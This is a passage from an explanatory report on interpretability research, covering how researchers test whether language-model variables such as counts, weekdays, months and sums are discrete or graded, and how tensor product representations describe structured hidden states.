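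States with the same value may also differ so little that even a graded readout shows no measurable effect. That is good enough for predicting the network's behavior on ordinary inputs, but anyone who plans to intervene on the count needs to know what happens further from the natural states.

### Rounding to a fixed list of values

A stronger version of this idea removes all the differences within a class at once. The researcher makes a list of *K* vectors in the subspace, such as the average state for each count, and replaces every state's component in that subspace with the nearest entry. The researcher then runs the rest of the network and measures how much its loss (average prediction error) rises on new inputs.

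The effect of rounding should depend on *K* differently for discrete and graded variables. A count from 0 to 20 has 21 values, so if it is discrete, rounding at *K* = 21 should barely raise the network's loss, and a larger *K* should not help further. If a graded variable is spread evenly over a range *R*, rounding it to *K* evenly spaced values leaves a mean squared error of *R*²/(12*K*²). Doubling *K* cuts this error to a quarter, and the network's loss should keep falling as *K* grows, with no particular value at which the improvement stops.

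The counting task is poorly suited to this test. Even if the count is graded, the network's states may already lie close to 21 points, in which case rounding would change them very little. The test is better suited to variables that naturally take intermediate values, such as the strength of a verb's preference for one sentence structure.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built rounding into the network. They gave parts of a transformer a "codebook", a learned list of vectors called codes, and replaced each part's output with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. They then fine-tuned the whole network with the codebooks in place.

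One task used sequences from a machine that moves at random between 100 states, with ten permitted moves from each. The original four-layer transformer produced permitted moves 96.8% of the time. With one code at a time in each attention head, the rate was 96.4%. With one code at a time in the MLPs as well, the rate dropped to 63.7%, and it took 128 codes at a time to raise it to 95.8%.

The codes behaved like values of a variable. In the network that used one code at a time in both places, the researchers replaced the MLP codes for one state with codes for another. The network's predictions then shifted almost entirely to those for the new state.

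Tamkin and colleagues also tried codebooks on a language model with 410 million parameters. With eight codes at a time in each attention head, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text dropped from 50.5% to 46.7%. They describe the loss as modest, but an ordinary model with 160 million parameters did equally well.

These networks show that a transformer can learn to work with discrete codes, but they are not good evidence that ordinary transformers already do so, because fine-tuning let the networks adapt. In preliminary experiments, the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the codebooks, which is much closer to a rounding test of the original network. Performance was significantly worse.

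Even this doesn't show that any particular variable is graded. The codebooks rounded a component's entire output, which may carry many variables, and a better list of codes might have done less damage. A good result with several codes at a time would also be hard to interpret, because choosing 4 codes from a list of 2,000 gives about 665 billion combinations, a finite set but far too large to be a short list of symbols. A test of one variable should round only that variable's subspace, leave the weights unchanged and use one stored vector at a time.

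### Adding noise and watching it disappear

If a network restores its count to the nearest whole number, it should correct small errors, but large errors should shift the count to a different whole number. Suppose we add 0.3 to a count of 10 during the response phase. After the next response, a network that restores whole numbers has a count of 9, and one with a graded count has 9.3. If we add 0.6 instead, the first network rounds 10.6 to 11 and counts down to 10, while the second has 9.6.

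The researcher should push the state along the count direction and then decode the count at later steps or layers. Recovery from random noise is weak evidence that the count is discrete, because a random vector added to a state of 128 numbers typically has only about 9% of its length along any one direction and so barely changes the count. A network could remove the rest of the noise and still keep the count perfectly graded.

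Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the direction matters in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated hidden states after an early layer by increasing angles and measured how far the state moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, and the researchers recorded the point at which this plateau ended. They did this for directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and for mixtures of two such directions. The results fitted the curve:

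(*x*/*x*₀)^*p* + (*y*/*y*₀)^*p* = 1

Here *x* and *y* are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions, and *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the sizes at which each direction alone ends the plateau. If *p* is 2 and the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a mixture ends the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If *p* is larger, it takes a larger mixture to end the plateau. In Gemma-2-9B, the median *p* was 2.30 for the contrasting-prompt directions and 2.02 for random ones.

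This difference is small, since an equal mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times the size that a single direction needs, or about 5% more when *p* is 2.30. The true effect may be larger, since the directions are only estimates. In a toy network whose features the researchers knew exactly, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features.

In these models, disturbances along one likely feature direction have more effect than disturbances spread over several, so a test with random noise may make a variable look more robust than it is. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that plateaus may not be a sign of error correction. The plateaus could reflect some other learned robustness, or natural states may lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the network may push disturbed states back onto it. A graded count could still vary freely along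 such a surface.

Finlayson and colleagues report that as artificial states passed through more layers of Llama, the growth in their length became more like that of natural states. They take this as evidence of error correction. But a state can return to the natural region without returning to its original value, so the result fits either view and is only weak evidence about whether any one variable is discrete.

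Transformers pose another difficulty because their attention layers can reread the earlier tokens. If a later layer recomputes the count from those tokens, the noise will disappear even if the count is graded. To isolate the effect of the MLPs, Finlayson and colleagues removed almost all the context in some of their experiments, but a counting network needs its context. A larger disturbance can distinguish rounding from recomputation. If we push the count more than halfway to the next number, a network that rounds will move it to that number, whereas one that recomputes it will return it to the original.

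### How averages turn steps into ramps

In all these tests, the researcher has to look at individual curves before averaging them. Suppose we mix many pairs of states, and the output jumps suddenly for every pair, but at values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of these curves is a straight line, which makes the variable look graded. Janiak and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the steepest slope of each curve, which doesn't depend on where the jump occurs, and then taking the median of the slopes.

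Neuroscientists have long argued over this problem. While a monkey decides which way a field of dots is moving, neurons in its lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seem to gradually raise or lower their firing rates. The usual explanation is that they accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that this gradual change appears only in averages over many trials. If a neuron's rate jumped once per trial, at a different time on each, the average would look just as gradual.

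The researchers fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts noisily towards a bound, and in the stepping model it jumps once to a high or low rate. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better. When the researchers aligned the trials by the estimated time of the jump, the average rate was nearly constant before and after it. They acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out ramps. A method that assumes one jump per trial will estimate a time for it even if the rate ramps, and aligning noisy ramps at their steepest points can make them look like steps.

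In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison between the stepping and ramping models was unfair because the stepping model could jump at any time, whereas the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of the evidence in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the accumulation could have started at different times too.

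They also cited experiments that resemble a test of intermediate values. The monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each of which counted for or against a choice by a different amount. The neurons responded to each shape with a graded change. If each neuron jumped only once per trial, later shapes should have changed the average less, because many neurons would already have jumped, but the effect didn't shrink.

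The comparison between stepping and ramping depended heavily on the choice of ramping model. In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons during decision-making*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) made both models' account of spiking more flexible, and the stepping model still described more neurons. But when they also gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a non-linear output, it described about as many neurons as the stepping model. For many neurons, the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from steps.

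Recording many neurons at once lets researchers follow a single decision without averaging over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) did this in LIP in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. They reported evidence that the population follows noisy accumulation on single trials, and the journal's assessment describes that evidence as convincing. Latimer and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, since neurons that step at different times can produce a ramp across the population.

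In artificial networks too, twenty neurons that each switch on at a different point along a scale can together represent a quantity that rises almost smoothly. Conversely, many units can switch during a change that has little effect on the output. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates (MLP units that control how much of a signal passes through) changed sign between two dissimilar prompts, but the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Researchers should therefore test the subspace that carries the variable instead of looking for steps in single neurons. Unlike neuroscientists, they can rerun the same input at every value of α and see directly whether the curve has a step.

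## Numbers, dates and counts in language models

Plots of a language model's hidden states show weekdays, months and whole numbers along circles, spirals and curves, which also contain points between these discrete values. The part of the model that tracks one of these quantities is therefore not necessarily a symbolic variable. Experiments on these shapes have supported some labels at one place in a network but not at another.

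### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that take more than one direction to represent. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in the states rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those rebuilt from another.

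The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also represents the weekdays in a circle, but it got only 8 of the weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would give.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues used the token that names the day. They fitted a linear map from the five directions in which the hidden states varied most to the points:

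circle(*d*) = (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7))

Researchers replaced the original day's point in a plane of the hidden state with another day's point, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral, the predicted day depended on the point's angle.

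This supports labeling the plane at that token "the day named in the question", but it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle.

The circle might also represent the time of the week as a graded variable. In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circle is continuous.

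Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average hidden states for the seven days of the week and moved hidden states along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, but at layer 28 it changed more smoothly. An earlier study by Wurgaft and colleagues had also found smooth changes at layer 28, where few layers remain to suppress small differences.

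The model represents the time of day, but not in the day's angle on the circle. If the angle tracked time, each day would take up about 51° of the circle, and 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. would be about 26° apart. In prompts such as "It was 15:00 on Monday", the time moved the state at most 6.3° from the day's average, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Gupta and colleagues also moved the day's state halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the state the same distance along a direction outside the plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

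When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state also stayed near one day's angle, but it moved towards the centre. For evenly balanced sentences, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than for sentences that committed to one day. The plane's angle may therefore represent a discrete variable, the day, and its radius a graded one, confidence. The evidence for the radius comes from reading the states, not from changing them.

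In ordinary web text, states for the same day were widely scattered, and some lay in the gaps between days. To test whether this scatter was meaningful, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting states from each one. This removed whatever the context added equally to all seven days. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters. From the raw plot alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model used the gaps.

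The best-supported label is "day of the week", with seven states. The failure to find anything between the days is stronger evidence for this label than the step pattern is. Part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, which are discrete, though some of it remained when the researchers excluded those scores. It is also unclear how reliably low sensitivity identifies states the model normally reaches.

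### Helices, digits and heuristics for whole numbers

Whole numbers don't start again after seven or twelve, but their digits do repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the hidden state for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

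The first quantity increases steadily while the others go around circles, so the line and any one circle together form a helix. The circle with period 100 gives a rough location, the one with period 10 gives the units digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even. For example, 27 is at 97.2° on the period-100 circle and at 252° on the period-10 circle, where 7 and 17 also lie.

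To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's version of the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The best layer of GPT-J gave these results:

| What replaced the hidden state | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real state for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
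| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any arrangement. The evidence supports the label "first number in the sum", stored largely as positions on circles, but not the helix as a complete description of how the model stores numbers. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the nine directions did better than the helix, at 6.65 against 5.16.

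The helix also correctly predicted the positions of numbers left out of the fitting, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as continuity. But those were whole numbers too, so the result doesn't show what the model would do with an internal state representing 27.5.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add by combining angles, a procedure called the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, this helix described the last token's state better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. This is good evidence that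 the model stores the sum, but weaker evidence that it adds by combining angles, because any method of adding would leave the same helix if the model stored the result in its usual format for numbers.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last. A noisy quantity of the kind discussed for the counting networks would instead produce answers close to the correct one.

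Circular probes fitted separately to each digit together recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The intervention gave a much weaker result. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva reflected one digit's point through the centre of its circle, which should change that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. Linear edits succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the circles clearly have some effect. But if the exact-match rate is treated as an IIA, even 15% is far too low to call a digit's circle *the* variable for that digit. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may pass some of the information on before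 the layer they changed. The evidence therefore supports, at most, the label "information about this digit, which the model partly uses".

The digit and helix accounts both put the units digit on a circle with period 10, but they differ on the tens. A circle for the tens digit puts 50 and 59 at the same point and jumps by 36° at 60, whereas the helix's period-100 circle moves by 3.6° for every number. We could test which account is right by combining the units information from the state for 42 with the rest of the number from the state for 59. If the model stores digits, the result should be 52, but if it stores a position on a smooth curve, the result should be 62, the number ending in 2 that is closest to 59.

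In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic with many narrow heuristics, carried out by individual neurons, instead of a single algorithm. For example, they classify one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern 005. This neuron raises the scores of the tokens "5", "005" and "05" the most.

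This description and the helix may apply to different levels, although they seem to conflict. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but ten such neurons, one for each final digit, could together produce the sum's position on the period-10 circle. Whether the model has a variable for the sum depends on whether swapping one subspace transfers the sum, not on how many rules the model used to compute it.

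### Two ways to work out "four months after November"

A model could answer a calendar question by rotating around a circle on which each month is 30° past the previous one. It could also use ordinary addition, adding the offset to the month's number and subtracting 12 if the sum exceeds 12. The table compares two questions with the same answer, March.

| Question | Rotation | Addition, then wrapping |
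|---|---|---|
| Four months after November | 330° + 120° = 450°, which is the same as 90° | 11 + 4 = 15, then 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Two months after January | 30° + 60° = 90° | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Swapping the result between these two runs doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because the answer is March either way. The researcher needs to copy the result into a prompt where 3 and 15 lead to different outputs, such as the sum "20 + 31 =". If the model adds first, copying the result from the November run should change the answer to 15, and copying from the January run should change it to 3. If the model rotates, both runs hold the same angle, so both copies should have the same effect.

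The swap has to happen before the model wraps the sum, because the two accounts predict the same result afterward. The researcher should therefore try several layers.

### Base-10 addition in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, reports this swap in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and plain sums of numbers up to 100.

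They first used DAS to find where the model combines its two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the question, swapping the starting item or the offset gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of test pairs for the three cyclic tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. The answer now had its own subspace, and swapping it gave the predicted answer in 85% of test pairs for months and 98% for weekdays. The same transition occurred at the same layer for plain sums.

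When the researchers copied the result from a month question into a plain sum, Llama gave the month question's sum, before it was wrapped around to a month, over 60% of the time. This includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions leave the hundreds digit unspecified because their sums are always small. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers, which fits the addition account but not the rotation account. Even when Llama had answered the month question wrongly, copying its result produced the correct sum in 63% of cases (for "twenty months after October", the correct sum is 30).

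Copying in the other direction also worked. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question made Llama answer "February", because 14 − 12 = 2. Across the three tasks, this copying succeeded at least 40% of the time at layer 18. For months, it succeeded about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without it.

Llama's ordinary mistakes are also evidence against rotation, which would make every starting month equally easy. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the others. Long offsets explain only part of this gap. Llama correctly answered 118 of the 144 questions with offsets of 12 or less: all 66 that stay within the year, and 52 of the 78 (67%) that pass the end of it.

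The sum has the format that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. The researchers trained linear probes on plain sums and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With the same probes, they found base-10 circles for months, weekdays and hours at layer 18. The circle for the answer's own cycle didn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

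Moving the state to a new sum on the base-10 circles shifted the model's answers towards the intended ones. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius, and the method still largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". Enlarging the circles this much takes the state far from anything the model normally produces, so the swaps are better evidence that Llama uses the sum.

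Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums and from 81% to 37% on month questions with offsets up to 12. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left accuracy at 86% on plain sums and 78% on the month questions.

Each neuron multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In one neuron, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. If both conditions hold, the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. Neurons with the same period write in different directions of one plane, and their outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle in that plane. For 18 + 4, the arrows point to "even" on the period-2 circle and to 2 on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 20.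 When the researchers switched off the two neurons that track whether the sum is even, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

These neurons follow narrow rules, much as Nikankin and colleagues describe. For plain addition, swapping a 16-dimensional subspace just after the MLP transferred the sum in 96.6% of test pairs. That subspace is therefore a good candidate for a variable that holds the sum, even though Llama computes the sum in many small pieces.

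The weekday results are less consistent. Llama seems to number the days from Monday = 5, so copying a result that should be 6 gives 10. But changing the positions on the circles worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. Saturday would be 10 in the first numbering, which has the same position as 0 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the two numberings are compatible for that day. The researchers say they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. They also chose both numberings after seeing results, so the evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months.

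In the earlier experiment on circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the circle at the token that names the day. This would change the answer in the same way whether the model then rotates the circle or converts the day to a number and adds the offset. The experiment therefore showed that the model reads the day from the circle, but not what it does with the day afterwards.

For month questions in Llama 3.1 8B, we can now label each stage separately. The circle at the month's token holds the starting month. The base-10 circles at the last token hold the sum before wrapping, and the circle that appears there in later layers holds the answer. A researcher who called all of these "the month" would wrongly expect the November and January runs to be interchangeable at layer 18. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves open how the model turns the sum into a month, whether it does the same when counting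 backwards, and whether other models work this way.

### Why the circles appear anyway

If Llama doesn't add months by moving around their circle, it may seem odd that it has one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such shapes to how often words appear near each other. They begin with word embeddings, a simple kind of model that gives each word a vector and learns only from these frequencies. The dot product of two words' vectors approximately matches:

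log(*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)))

*P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities. The quantity is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose that the dot product of two seasons' vectors is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter satisfy this. The only other solutions are rotations or reflections of these four, so the seasons must lie on a circle, even if the model never calculates anything about seasons.

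The example works because the quantity depends only on how far apart two seasons are, not on which seasons they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and show that it approximately holds for months and historical years in real text. They prove that evenly spaced words on a repeating cycle then have vectors made of sine and cosine waves. If the association between words falls off exponentially with distance, the size of the *n*th wave is proportional to:

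*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

Here σ sets how quickly the association fades, on a scale where half the cycle has length 1. With σ = 1, the second and third waves are about a half and a third as large as the first. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a circle, and further directions add ripples. For sequences that don't repeat, such as historical years, the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a language model.

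When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to place them. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words could restore the order, but number words could not.

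The theory is exact only for word embeddings, whereas a language model's hidden states also depend on context. Association that fades with distance produces waves whose amplitude falls steadily as their period gets shorter, so it wouldn't by itself make periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out for numbers. Those periods could stand out if numbers that share a last digit also tend to occur in similar contexts, but this is a conjecture.

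We should therefore expect a circle of months in any model that learns these statistics, whether or not it can do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 fits this, since it has a weekday circle but scores near chance at such arithmetic. So a shape is weak evidence that a model computes with it. It isn't evidence against this either, since a model can learn to compute with a shape it acquired for other reasons.

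### Counting characters in a line

A model does seem to compute with its curve when it tracks line length. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a language model has to start a new line before any word that wouldn't fit. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break along a rippled curve, and that attention heads transform this curve to estimate how much room is left. Interventions supported their account. Karkada and colleagues cite the study as an example of a model that uses the geometry of its hidden states.

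The count has a specific role in deciding when to break the line, which supports the label "characters so far in this line". This role doesn't settle whether the count is discrete. Each sparse feature was active for a different range of counts along the curve, but these classes may come from the method, as with vector quantization.

An imprecise count is also good enough for this task most of the time. If the line can hold 80 characters and the model has used 40, an error of 5 does not affect whether a six-letter word fits. If the model has used 73, a space and the word fill the line exactly, so an error of 1 can change the decision. A test for a graded count should therefore use words that fit or fail to fit by one character, and check whether the probability of a line break jumps at the limit or rises gradually around it.

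## Representations built from several symbols

A count or a month has one value at a time, but a sentence contains several symbols at once, and its meaning depends on their arrangement. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words. The order of addition makes no difference, so if a network represented each sentence only as the sum of its word vectors, both would have the same hidden state and later layers could not distinguish them.

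Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network that distinguishes the two sentences must bind each word to its position, so a symbolic reading has to explain how the hidden state records the pairings as well as the words. The network could use a separate vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But it would then need 200,000 unrelated vectors for 10,000 words and 20 positions, and it could not apply what it learned about cats as subjects to cats as objects.

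### Tensor product representations

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a more economical scheme, the tensor product representation. It has one set of vectors for fillers (the items in a structure) and another for roles (the positions they occupy). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the tensor product of the two vectors. The sum of the grids for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

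Suppose each vector has two numbers:

- fillers: cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1)
- roles: subject = (0.6, 0.8), object = (0.8, −0.6)

The verb would need a third role and longer role vectors, but it would add the same grid to both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| Pair or sentence | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Dogs as object | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
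| **"Cats chase dogs" (sum)** | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs as subject | 1.8, 2.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Cats as object | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.6, −1.2 |
| **"Dogs chase cats" (sum)** | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can recover the words from them. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we take the dot product of each row with the subject vector. This gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. The same calculation with the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

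This step, known as unbinding, is exact if the role vectors are at right angles, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes. If they aren't, different multipliers can still recover the fillers exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the subject and the object had the same role vector, the grid would depend only on the sum of the two fillers, and we would lose the order again.

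*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that binding and unbinding are linear or bilinear operations. A later layer could therefore find the subject with an ordinary weight matrix.

A hidden state is a list rather than a grid, and its length may not match. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore use a version with one more step:

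*h* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the filler and role vectors of the *i*th pair, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix *W* linearly transforms the grid into a list of the right length, and *b* is a fixed vector. After this step, every neuron may carry part of every pair, so nobody could see the structure by looking at the numbers.

### Replacing hidden states with an equation

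McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks, which nobody designed to use tensor products, learn something equivalent. Their method, called DISCOVER, has four steps.

1. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. Record the network's hidden states on many inputs.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the equation's output is as close as possible to the recorded states.
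4. On new inputs, replace the hidden state with the equation's output and let the rest of the network continue. The approximation accuracy is the share of inputs for which the whole output is correct.

DAS adjusts its rotation until swaps produce the outputs a program predicts. DISCOVER is fitted only to the hidden states, not the network's outputs, so it can't learn to supply the right answers the way a flexible alignment map can.

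The equation can also fail, because it is quite restrictive. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, the states for four lists of letters have to satisfy:

*h*(Q M Z) − *h*(Q S) + *h*(V S) = *h*(V M Z)

The contributions of Q as first letter and S as second letter cancel, which leaves V, M and Z. Nothing built into a non-linear network makes this rule hold.

### Lists of letters in small networks

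The researchers first trained small networks to copy a list of one to six letters, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. They trained ten networks on each task for each of four architectures. Ordinary transformers keep a separate hidden state for every letter, so each state may need to hold only one pair. To make the test harder, the researchers also built "bottleneck" transformers, whose output can use only one state for the whole list.

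They then fitted the equation with five different sets of roles. The table gives the role of M in the list Q M Z C under each set.

| Kind of role | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third from last | 6 |
| Both positions | one letter before, two after | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | present | 1 |

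Roles that combine both positions worked well in every case, with an average approximation accuracy of 0.973 for the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations of network and task. Positions from the left generally did better in networks that copied, and positions from the right in networks that reversed. Roles without positions failed on all three tasks, as expected, because every task depends on order. Roles based on neighbours always did worse than roles based on both positions, even though there were about 35 times as many of them, so having more adjustable vectors doesn't explain the latter's success.

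A fourth task, sorting the letters alphabetically, gave weaker results. Even the best roles averaged only 0.871 in ordinary transformers and 0.935 in GRUs. These networks may use roles that the researchers didn't try, or their states may only roughly fit the equation. The order of the input doesn't matter for sorting, and roles without positions now worked at least reasonably well, which suggests that networks record positions mainly when the task requires them.

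### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in a language model

The same researchers applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it six tasks: short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of Python, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (into the passive, the present tense or a question).

For this model, the researchers replaced the hidden states in all 25 layers, at the first token that could differ between inputs and at every token after it. They left only the states for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. The model then had to write its answer from the equation's states. Analysing this one model took more than 3,000 GPU hours.

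The best roles combined a token's position with the position of the state that contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the equation represents the state at "helped" as a sum of three pairs, one each for "The", "spy" and "helped". In this sum, the role of "spy" is "subject noun, in the state of the verb", and its role in the state at "poet" is different. With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Accuracy was lower with roles that let each state hold only its own token, so the states seem to combine information from several tokens.

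The equation adds one contribution per token, so it has no term that depends on two digits together, which a stored product would normally require. The model could still answer most of the arithmetic problems, so it must be able to do the multiplication while writing the answer, even if it computes the product earlier in an ordinary run.

The equation doesn't show how the network produces such states. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

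### Editing one part of a structure

A good approximation of the whole state doesn't show that the network treats its parts separately. To test whether it does, the researchers subtracted the equation's vector for one pair from a real hidden state and added the vector for another pair.

In the example with cats and dogs, suppose birds = (2, −1). Subtracting the grid for cats as subject and adding the grid for birds as subject turns (3, −1), (2, 1) into (3.6, −0.2), (0.2, −1.4). All four numbers change, but unbinding the object still gives (3, 1), or dogs, while unbinding the subject now gives (2, −1), or birds.

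In GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers made 31 kinds of edit and tested each kind 100 times. On average, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input in 90.3% of cases. Some of the edits were:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Change which variable the program passes to the function | 0.96 |
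| Move a letter from one list in a program to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

Most of these are above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

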